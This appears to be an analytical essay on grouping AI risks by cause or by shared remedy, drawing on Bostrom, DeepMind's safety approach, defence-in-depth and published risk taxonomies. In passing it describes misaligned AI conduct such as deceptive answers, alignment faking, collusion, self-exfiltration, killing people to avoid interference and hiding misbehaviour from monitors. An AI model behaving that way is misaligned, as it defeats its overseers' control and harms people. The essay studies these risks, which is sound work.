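In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom asked what would happen if people invented something that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means in a world much like the present one, where police cannot reliably stop every small group, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

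| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A global authority that can bind states |
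| Type-2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation that all states adopt and enforce |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people who take ordinary care are unlucky | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

A and B are both Type-1 if the pathogen is deadly enough and easy enough to make. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who could make one in a year and kill billions with a single release. That would qualify, but a nuclear bomb that the same group could build in a year might not, because it would destroy much less. AI would matter here mainly by reducing the skill or time the group needed.

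C is harder to classify, and Bostrom's treatment of accidents shows why. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but they could have been wrong. A 1954 hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons when physicists had expected 6. Bostrom imagines that the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but Bostrom would place the disaster largely in Type-2a, because rivalry had pushed the scientists into taking the risk. He reserves Type-0 for disasters that would have happened even if everyone had coordinated properly.

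By this test, C is Type-0 if the developers of a superintelligent agent took ordinary care, had no close competitor and misjudged the agent. If they released it early because a competitor was close behind, C belongs in Type-2a with E. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example of Type-2a. He had already separated accidents from competitive pressure, without having to decide whom to blame, four years before Krueger complained that the word "accident" hides that pressure.

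Bostrom's types also lead to different remedies. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few such people may be enough to destroy it. Making a handful of powerful states more peaceful could reduce Type-2a risk by far more. The general remedy for Type-1 is alarming, since it might mean watching everyone all the time. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots and does not say whether it would be worthwhile overall.

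### Where one mechanism ends

Bostrom groups A and B together, while Kasirzadeh's scheme separates them. Described broadly, the cases share a mechanism, since in both a person makes and releases a pathogen. A more detailed description gives them different mechanisms, because in A a model answers the person's questions and corrects his mistakes, while in B he has to work from published papers and find his own errors. Both descriptions are true, so no fact about pathogens shows which grouping is right.

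Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that this problem is general. He held that convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a category, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He was responding to philosophers who had hoped that shared mechanisms would give scientific categories an objective basis, independent of what people thought.

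Onishi and Serpico set out three difficulties behind this argument. One is that it is not obvious which factors are parts of a mechanism and which are its surroundings. An account of the Uber crash could stop at the disabled brake, or it could also include the new chief executive and the market for self-driving cars. Another is choosing between a detailed and a schematic description, which is why people disagree over A and B.

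Grouping by cause is also difficult because causes and effects don't match up one to one. In HIV infection, different initial causes can lead to the same symptoms, while in late syphilis the same initial cause can lead to different conditions. Doctors who classify diseases by how they begin will therefore get a different list from those who classify them by what is now happening in the body. AI risks present the same problem, since one rivalry can have many outcomes.

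Philosophers have proposed ways around this. One proposal replaces mechanisms with looser networks of causes, but Onishi and Serpico find that the choice of network still depends on what the investigator wants to know. Another leaves out causes and relies only on properties that reliably occur together, which Onishi and Serpico think leaves some scientific reasoning unexplained. They conclude that human interests will remain part of any satisfactory account, and that the best classification may depend on whether one wants to prevent, treat or explain a disease.

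That does not make causal groupings arbitrary. Craver says that convention settles them only in part, and once someone has chosen a purpose, evidence can settle much of the rest. An AI developer deciding what its model should refuse to answer would normally separate A from B. But if experiments showed that people with the model did no better than people with a search engine, the developer would have a good reason to treat A and B as the same problem.

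### Whether a shared cause means a shared remedy

People often sort risks by cause because they expect each cause to have its own remedy. A commenter on Krueger's post, zeshen, gave the example of guns. Better safety rules could prevent someone from firing a real gun he mistakes for a prop, laws and security could prevent school shootings, and better international relations could prevent wars. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, but the expectation is still worth testing on other examples.

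Three of the catastrophes that Avin and colleagues studied, an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war, could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for several years. People could prepare for all three by developing ways to produce food without sunlight. Governments that considered each danger alone might underrate this remedy, because they would count only one of its three uses at a time.

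These catastrophes begin differently, and only one of them involves a human decision. They share a remedy because they all lead to a loss of sunlight, and the remedy deals with the effects of that loss. Deflecting asteroids, by contrast, would do nothing about volcanoes. Avin and colleagues also warn that covering several risks is not enough to give a remedy priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of each risk matter.

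Competitive pressure is a case where the expectation fails. Uber's engineers gave up some safety because they feared looking worse than their competitors, and armies may do the same with autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would use such weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". In both cases, fear of falling behind can lead people to use a system they know is risky.

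Within a country, a legislature can impose the same safety rules on every car company, and courts can make the companies pay for the harm they cause. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. States have no comparable authority above them, so governments would first have to agree on limits, find ways to monitor compliance and be able to punish violators. Governments have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a car regulator's rules would be of little help in negotiating such an agreement.

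One could reply that the causes were never the same, because the lack of a common authority is part of what drives an arms race. That is a reasonable way to draw the boundary of the mechanism, and Craver's argument allows it. But the boundary is drawn there because different remedies work on either side of it, and dividing causes until each has its own remedy is already a way of grouping by remedy.

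## Grouping by shared remedy

One can start from the remedies instead of dividing causes until each has its own remedy. Two risks then belong together if the same measures would reduce both, however different their causes.

### A table of risks and remedies

One can build the groups from a table with risks as rows, remedies as columns and a mark wherever a remedy would reduce a risk. The table below covers three of the six cases: a pathogen made with AI (A), the same pathogen made without it (B) and a disobedient AI agent (C). It is only an illustration, since the marks are judgements and the list of remedies is far from complete.

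| Risk | 1. Limit access to the model | 2. Monitor the model's behaviour | 3. Screen DNA orders | 4. Disease surveillance | 5. Alignment training | 6. Testing before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| B | | | Yes | Yes | | |
| C | | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |

Limiting access means controlling who can use a model. Disease surveillance means watching hospitals, laboratories and sewage for signs of an outbreak. Alignment training means training a model to do what its developer intends.

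The overlap between two risks is the number of remedies they share, divided by the number that reduce at least one of them. This ratio, known as the Jaccard index, runs from 0, when the risks share no remedies, to 1, when they share all of them.

A and B share two remedies out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. A and C share only monitoring, out of six remedies, so their overlap is about 0.17. B and C share no remedies. By this measure, the two people who make pathogens belong in one group and the agent in another.

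The result depends on how finely the columns divide the remedies. Splitting the first remedy into three (checking users' identities, releasing the model gradually and blocking certain uses) gives A six remedies and lowers its overlap with B from 0.5 to 0.33, although the two risks are as alike as before.

Columns that are too broad cause the opposite problem. If the table also included the grid failure (D) and the biased hiring model (F), "testing before deployment" might be the only column marked in either row, and their overlap would be 1. But an engineer tests a grid controller by simulating broken lines, and an auditor tests a hiring model by comparing the applicants it rejects. Neither test would reveal anything about the other system.

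A reasonable rule is to count a remedy as shared only if implementing it once reduces both risks. Screening DNA orders is a shared remedy for A and B because a company checks each order the same way whether or not the customer had help from AI. Monitoring is only partly shared between A and C. A developer can use the same logs and some of the same staff to catch dangerous users and disobedient agents, but the staff have to look for different things.

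Simple marks also don't show how much each remedy helps. Estimates of how much each remedy reduces each risk could replace them, though hardly anyone has such numbers. The overlap would then be the sum of the smaller number in each column divided by the sum of the larger ones. If screening DNA orders cut both A and B by 50%, and every other remedy cut the risks it was marked for by 10%, the overlap between A and B would be 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. This is higher than the overlap from simple marks because the most effective remedy is one they share.

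### Whose remedies count

Few organisations can use all six remedies. An AI developer can limit access to its model, monitor it, train it and test it, but it doesn't normally screen DNA orders or run a disease surveillance system. Without those two columns, B has no marks and drops out of the developer's table. A health ministry might be able to arrange only DNA screening and surveillance. In its table, A and B have identical rows, and C drops out.

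| Who is deciding | Remedies available | Overlap of A and B | Overlap of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can use all six | 1 to 6 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| An AI developer | 1, 2, 5, 6 | B drops out | 0.25 |
| A health ministry | 3, 4 | 1 | C drops out |

Neither the developer nor the ministry has made a mistake, so "group by remedy" is incomplete advice until somebody specifies whose remedies to count.

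If each organisation counts only its own remedies, the developer can compare monitoring with testing, and the ministry can compare DNA screening with surveillance. But neither has a reason to ask whether another million pounds would reduce A more if spent on monitoring or on DNA screening. A government or large charity that could fund either would need the full table to make that comparison.

An organisation's options can also change. If an AI developer decided to help pay for DNA screening, B would return to the developer's table.

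### Experts' ratings of 27 measures

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, collected judgements for a much larger table. They asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The list included only measures that a provider of a large AI model could take, so it left out DNA screening.

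The study highlights eight measures with broad support. The percentages show the share of experts who agreed that a measure would be effective, for the risks with the lowest and highest agreement.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
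| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
| Outside audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Company governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Risk limits that halt development or deployment | 51% | 78% |

Turning these ratings into marks requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off changes the overlap between risks even though the experts' opinions stay the same. At 50% agreement, all eight measures apply to all four risks, so every pair of risks has an overlap of 1. At 60%, the last three measures lose at least one mark each, and the overlap between some risks falls below 1.

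The high overlap among these eight measures overstates how much the four risks share across all 27 measures, because Uuk and colleagues chose the eight partly for having expert support for every risk. Most of the eight are also ways of finding problems, which someone must then fix. Auditing a model for bias doesn't show whether it can help make a weapon. Incident reporting is closer to a shared remedy, since one reporting system could handle all four risks.

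Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore describe how well remedies would work under ideal conditions. They are also opinions rather than measurements of effectiveness. A quarter of the 303 people invited responded, and only about 8% of respondents worked in industry.

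### Google DeepMind's four areas

The AI developer Google DeepMind has also used remedies to decide how to divide AI risks in the first place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper considers a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Severe harm means harm large enough to significantly damage humanity.

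The researchers wanted broad groups of routes to harm "that can be addressed through similar mitigation strategies". They arrived at four.

| Area | Main driver | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | Training the model to refuse, limiting access, monitoring, protecting the model from theft |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | An AI system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Better oversight during training, monitoring, limiting what the system can reach |
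| Mistakes | The real world is complex | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance | Testing, gradual deployment, automatic checks on each action |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and similar forces | People gradually hand political and economic decisions to AI systems | New norms and institutions, often different for each risk |

The researchers chose these areas with remedies in mind but defined them by cause. The boundary between misuse and misalignment, for instance, depends on whether the person or the AI system has bad intent. They explain that defences against ill-intentioned people differ greatly from defences against ill-intentioned AI. So they use the cause to predict quickly which remedies will work, without filling in a table for every risk.

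The prediction is only approximate, because monitoring and access limits appear under both misuse and misalignment. For misuse, limiting access means allowing only vetted people to use a dangerous model. For misalignment, it means restricting the files and systems the model can reach, as one would for an employee who might be disloyal. By the rule that a shared remedy only has to be put in place once, these are mostly different remedies with the same name.

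The grouping would change if the first column of the illustrative table counted both kinds of access limit as one remedy and testing before deployment also counted for A, since developers do test whether models can help people make weapons. A and C would then share three of six remedies, an overlap of 0.5, while the overlap of A and B would fall to 0.4. The pathogen made with AI (A) would be closer to the disobedient agent (C) than to the pathogen made without AI (B).

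Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They would start by applying the remedies from both areas, and leave remedies specific to the combination to future work.

Cases A, C, D and E (companies that release unsafe systems because of competition) fit the four areas in order. F, the biased hiring model, is more surprising because it closely resembles one of the paper's examples of misalignment, models that reject too many loan applications from minority groups. The paper includes such models because it defines what an AI system "knows" broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for a harmful output lies in the system or its training, and one could in principle predict the output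 from it.

By contrast, a joke about death is a mistake if the user is at a funeral and hasn't told the AI system, because the reason the joke causes harm lies outside the system. The distinction makes sense for remedies, because a developer can look inside the model for a bias but not for the fact that a user is at a funeral. It also puts F and C in the same area, although only one of them would call for limiting an agent's access to files. In practice, ordinary hiring bias falls outside the paper's main concern, since harm that happens regularly does not count as severe.

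The researchers define four areas of risk and put two of them, mistakes and structural risks, out of scope. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, since it has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. Defences that withstand an adversary should also withstand an honest error. The researchers name two main exceptions: an AI scientist might invent something destructive without realising it, and armies might use AI in very dangerous settings because they fear falling behind.

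The paper omits structural risks because each often needs its own approach and because a developer can do little about norms and institutions. These are fair reasons for a company to focus on other risks, but they make structural risk an odd category in a scheme based on shared remedies. The paper's examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to dictatorships that AI helps to make permanent, and it is hard to think of one measure that would do much about both. They are grouped together mainly because they don't fit elsewhere, much like the "other" categories in the EPA's list.

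A government might divide the area differently. A law requiring every company to test and monitor its models would relieve the competitive pressure in E and reduce A and C, so a legislator could reasonably group the three.

### Three defence layers

Remedies also differ in when they act. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts extinction risks by how people could stop them at each of three stages, called defence layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover.

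A risk has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so it belongs to three classes, one for each layer. The researchers illustrate this with five examples.

| Example | Origin (prevention) | Scaling (response) | Endgame (resilience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
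| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they can't interfere | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The classes of origin depend on how many people are involved and what they know. A small group can cause harm deliberately (the malicious class), through an accident it knew was possible, or through a danger it had not foreseen. In a conflict, many people cause harm deliberately.

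The scaling classes describe how the damage grows. An asteroid strike is large from the start. A pandemic cascades through many small steps, so people have many chances to interrupt it. A nuclear war grows through leverage, because a few people's decisions can multiply the damage enormously.

The last column describes how the catastrophe leads to human extinction. A vector risk spreads through something people carry with them, such as a virus. A habitat risk ruins the environment, and a capability risk removes something that society needs for its long-term survival. In an agency risk, a person or AI system deliberately tries to reach everyone.

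The asteroid and the false alarm have different origins, so they need separate prevention, but they share an endgame, so they need the same food stores. The two nuclear wars grow in the same way but start and end differently. Grouping risks separately at each layer avoids having to decide which similarity matters most.

A and B fall into the same three classes because both involve the deliberate release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person. The scheme doesn't record whether the attackers used AI, so it misses a difference in how the two can be prevented. In the illustrative table, A has three preventive remedies and B has one, and their overlap is 0.33. The overlap rises to 1 in the response layer, which applies after the pathogen is released, because the only remedy the table lists there is disease surveillance, which applies to both.

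C matches the fifth example if the agent is powerful enough to threaten everyone. In 2020 the researchers called that risk unseen because nobody knew of an algorithm that would behave that way. Developers such as Google DeepMind now plan for deceptive AI systems, so the same event might count as an accident today. The risk would then have changed class because people learned more about it.

### Halving the probability

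Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a formula for the probability *p* that a risk causes extinction:

*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The most worrying risks are those for which none of the three is tiny.

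Suppose *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.01, so that *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Reducing *c* by 0.1 halves it, and *p* falls to one in two thousand. Reducing *g* by the same 0.1 lowers *p* only to one in 1,250. A much smaller reduction in *e*, from 0.01 to 0.005, also halves *p*.

The researchers therefore recommend asking how many times one can halve each factor. Halving any factor halves *p*, whereas the effect of subtracting a fixed amount depends on the other two. A budget that could halve *c* once or *e* three times should go to *e*, because that would reduce *p* to an eighth of its original value instead of a half.

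A factor close to 1 may be hard to halve even once. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. If every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk and the budget is large enough, the researchers recommend spending on all three, because the first improvements to each layer are usually the cheapest.

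They list several limits. The formula helps divide money between layers for a given risk, but they don't use it to divide money between risks. The boundaries between layers are not sharp, and some measures help at more than one layer. They also leave out interactions, such as how travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

Interactions matter for A and B too. Halving *c* halves *p* only if *g* and *e* stay the same. If DNA screening stopped mainly careless amateurs, the attackers who got past it would be more skilled on average, and their pathogens might be harder to contain. Screening would still help, but less than the formula implies.

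### Remedies that nobody has found

Both the table and the layers work best when people know the remedies. A risk with no known remedy has an empty row, so its overlap with any other risk is 0, or undefined (0 divided by 0) if the other row is also empty. A strict grouping by remedy would therefore leave out the risks that most need research.

One can add columns for remedies that people hope to find, but the marks in them are guesses. One such remedy is unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. If it worked, it would reduce A and the version of C in which the agent sets out to make a pathogen. Shah and colleagues describe it as technically elusive so far and worry that it would also damage useful abilities.

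They are just as uncertain about alignment training. At one extreme, today's methods may be largely sufficient. At the other, it may be impossible to supervise a system with superhuman abilities. If the pessimists are right, C loses its fifth mark, and its overlap with A rises from 0.17 to 0.2. C would then be more dangerous, but the higher overlap would indicate only that A and C were slightly more alike. Overlap is useful for dividing up work, but it doesn't measure safety.

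When a risk has no known remedy, its cause is probably the best available clue to where to look for one. For example, someone who knows that a model's hidden goals came from its training at least knows to study training.

### Remedies that stop working

A mark can also be right for a few years and then become wrong. A standard form of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this stops working once people can no longer tell whether an answer is right. The mark for alignment training in C's row may therefore become wrong as models grow more capable, even if the training stays the same.

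A and B show how the groups can change as a result. While no model can help anybody make a pathogen, limiting access to models prevents nothing, and A is effectively the same problem as B. Once models can help, the developer's remedies start to matter for A, and its overlap with B falls below 1. If somebody then publishes the weights of a capable model, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run it on their own computers and train away its refusals. The developer can no longer limit access or monitor use, so A is left with the same remedies as B, DNA screening and disease surveillance, and their overlap returns to 1.

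This may already be true of older models, while newer ones remain under their developers' control. Officials who group risks by remedy have to revise the groups as models spread, which they wouldn't have to do if they grouped by technology. That is a real drawback, but a category that stays the same while its remedies disappear isn't much use to officials either.

### Risks that need several remedies

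A mark means that a remedy reduces a risk, but not that it is enough by itself. Some remedies do almost nothing alone. Vetting users does little to stop the person in A if he can steal a copy of the model, and preventing theft does little if the developer lets anyone use it. Someone who tested each measure separately might leave both columns blank, even though the two would work together. Such measures should share a single column.

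The package may also include action by other companies. Shah and colleagues note that if only one developer adds safeguards, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. So the remedy for A partly depends on solving E, which is outside the scope of their paper.

Having many remedies is less reassuring if they all fail together. Dung and Mai compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. But if they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than the 1% chance with the single safeguard.

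To see which case applies to alignment, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. These include very rapid gains in AI capability, models that pretend to be aligned from early in training, and AI systems that collude with each other. The comparison relies on reasoning about how each technique works, with little direct evidence, and they describe it as exploratory.

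The overlap measure works for failures as well as for remedies. According to the paper, training with human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and training with feedback from another AI system is vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. The two methods have an overlap of 5/6, or 0.83, so using both adds little protection over using one.

Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, have much less in common. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the developer rewards the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Apart from cost, the two techniques share only one of six conditions, which is that models may behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Dung and Mai are unsure about cost in the case of debate. They think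 combining the techniques could be promising, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

Splitting alignment training into several columns would therefore make C look better protected than it is. Anyone counting two techniques as separate remedies would first have to check that they don't fail under the same conditions.

Remedies can also undermine each other. A developer that monitors a model during training may be tempted to improve the training by penalising the model whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving. Shah and colleagues warn that this could teach the model to hide its bad behaviour. The monitor would then be less reliable.

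### Remedies that reduce one risk and raise another

Alignment training may reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this conflict for AGI, defined as AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, which is a more demanding definition than Google DeepMind's. Such a system might take power from humanity if it had goals that its developers didn't intend. If it faithfully did what its operators wanted, they might use it to take power for themselves.

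The argument's premise is that people can carry out a complicated plan with an AI system only if the system reliably does what they want. An unaligned AI would therefore be little help to someone planning harm. Alignment training would benefit a dictator as much as a doctor because it makes AI more reliable.

Some of today's techniques already show how this might happen. Human feedback makes models more helpful and honest, and so better at explaining dangerous things accurately. Developers also train models to be harmless, but users keep finding ways around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Representation engineering can make a model less honest as easily as more honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" introduced a method in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, and acknowledged that the method would also make harmful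 systems easier to train.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. If a system were aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, nobody could turn it against any of them. A system might also keep the goals it had at the end of training and refuse to follow anyone who later wanted something different. That would make it harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if the original goals were wrong. They regard the size of the conflict as an empirical question and admit their answer is speculative.

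Whether alignment training makes A more likely depends largely on what one compares it with. A model with no such training would be much less useful to the person in A. But companies have commercial reasons to make models helpful, as Dung and Mai note about human feedback, and would probably do so even if nobody worried about misalignment. A model trained both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests makes A less likely than one trained only to be helpful. The conflict is therefore most serious for research that gives people more precise control over models than companies would have developed anyway.

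The illustrative table cannot show a conflict, because a blank cell could mean either that a remedy has no effect or that it makes the risk worse. A minus sign in A's row under alignment training could mark the second case. If every remedy that affects both risks, for better or worse, then counted as shared, A and C would share two out of six, and their overlap would double to 0.33.

Grouping risks by shared remedy seems the better way to decide who should work together, because two separate offices could each choose sensible measures for their own risk and never notice that one was making the other's job harder. Publishing a model's weights, for example, lets independent researchers study alignment and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also gives criminals the model.

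Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that would reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, or at least reduce one without raising the other. Among technical measures, they favour making models harder to manipulate and controlling what AI systems can do even if they are misaligned. But they expect more from social measures: slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, making companies liable for harm and checking the identities of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Most of these need a government to impose them, so a developer that listed only remedies it could carry out itself would leave them out.

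## What existing AI risk taxonomies group by

Most published taxonomies of AI risk sort by cause, by kind of harm, or by a mixture of the two, and few sort by remedy. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for schemes that cover many kinds of AI risk and found 74, all but five from after 2020. They copied 1,725 categories and subcategories from these schemes into a public database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and built two taxonomies of their own to organise it.

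Three older schemes group AI risks quite differently. *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022) lists six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from the way people interact with chatbots; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks to whole societies by who would be accountable for them.

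The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, groups risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Staff at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, wrote *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which uses ten categories.

The table compares these schemes, with the Repository's two taxonomies in separate rows. It omits Case B, the pathogen made without AI, because that case falls outside all the schemes. None of these works discusses the other five cases, so their placements are judgements.

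| Taxonomy | What defines a category | Do its members share a cause? | Do they share remedies? | Where the cases go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Mostly the kind of harm | Rarely | Sometimes | A: malicious uses. F: discrimination. C, D, E: no clear place |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cause | Broadly | Partly | A: malicious use. C: rogue AIs. D: organisational risks, if catastrophic. E: AI race. F: no place |
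| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable | Partly | Rarely | A: criminal weaponisation. C, D, F: worse than expected, if large enough. E: diffusion of responsibility or wilful indifference |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Who acted, with what intent, and when | Broadly | Rarely | A: human, intentional. C: AI, intentional. D, F: AI, unintentional. E: human, intent unclear |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Mostly the kind of harm | Sometimes | Sometimes | A: weapons and mass harm. C: AI pursuing its own goals. D: lack of robustness. E: competitive dynamics. F: unfair discrimination |
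| Bengio and colleagues | Mostly cause | Broadly | Partly | A: malicious use. C: malfunctions. D: malfunctions, if the system is general-purpose. E, F: no clear place |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Mostly the kind of harm, then the test that detects it | Sometimes | Sometimes | A: security and misuse. C: agentic AI. D: reliability. E: no clear place. F: bias and fairness |

### The schemes of 2022 and 2023

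Weidinger and colleagues wrote about language models when people used them mainly to produce text. Most of their risk areas describe a kind of harm, but "malicious uses" describes a cause. Using a model to spread lies could therefore fall under either malicious uses or misinformation.

Slattery and colleagues tried to fit the risks in their database into these six areas. The risks that most often did not fit concerned the safety and failure of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance. The disobedient agent (C), the grid failure (D) and the race to release unsafe systems (E) are all risks of these kinds.

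Hendrycks and colleagues sorted risks by cause from the start, using four categories: intentional (malicious use), environmental (the race), accidental (organisational risks) and internal (rogue AIs). This is close to the older division into misuse, accidents and structure, except that rogue AIs no longer count as accidents. E has its own category, rogue AIs, but could also belong under the race if a company released the agent too early because of a rival. The scheme covers only catastrophes, so it leaves out the biased hiring model (F).

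Critch and Russell wanted a complete list, so they derived their types of risk from a series of questions. If no single group is responsible for the technology, the type is diffusion of responsibility. If one group is responsible, they then ask whether it expected a large effect, whether it expected harm and whether it wanted harm. The answers lead to the other five types: impacts bigger than expected, impacts worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation.

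The questions resemble the legal scale that runs from intent to blameless accident. They help in deciding whom to hold responsible, but they help less in choosing a remedy. The "worse than expected" category could include a disobedient agent, a faulty grid controller and a biased hiring tool, if each did enough damage, and an engineer would have to fix each one differently.

Later schemes focus more on AI agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks, and found that all those that directly cover agents date from 2025 or later. Some writers have also tried to group risks by what people can do about them, as Google DeepMind did with its four areas.

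### The MIT Repository's two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues needed two taxonomies because some of the 74 schemes described how risks arise and others described the harms, and the two kinds of category didn't fit together. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gave the example of "diffusion of responsibility", which doesn't correspond to any narrower category such as "noisy training data".

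The causal taxonomy started as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which was revised until its categories were stable. Coders recorded whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether the risk was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question had an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

AI systems were the stated cause of 42% of the risks, and people of 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Risks after deployment made up 62%, and those before it 13%. These figures show which risks the taxonomies list and how they describe them. The coders kept to each source's wording and did not record how likely or severe any risk was. A risk that appears in 30 taxonomies therefore adds about 30 entries to the count, even if it is less severe than a risk that appears in only one.

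In E, companies in a race release their systems on purpose but don't want the harm. Under the Repository's definition, the harm is intentional if the companies expected it and unintentional otherwise, so a coder would need to know what their managers believed.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the taxonomy to choose remedies, such as required training for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI systems. The six cases don't support this, because knowing who acted last doesn't show who is best placed to intervene. A person causes the harm in A, but training a model to refuse his questions is a technical measure. An AI system causes the outage in D, but one of the best remedies is an operator who knows when to take over.

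The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. On average, the published schemes covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% of schemes covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems.

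Some of the subdomains contain risks with very different remedies. One, for example, groups biological weapons with cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and other means of mass harm. Screening DNA orders would do nothing about a computer virus or an armed drone, and better computer security would do little about a biological weapon.

By contrast, the subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" comes close to grouping risks by remedy. It covers capabilities that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failure. Unlearning, if it worked, would reduce the risk from all three. A would fit here as well as under weapons, but the coders put each risk only in the most relevant subdomain.

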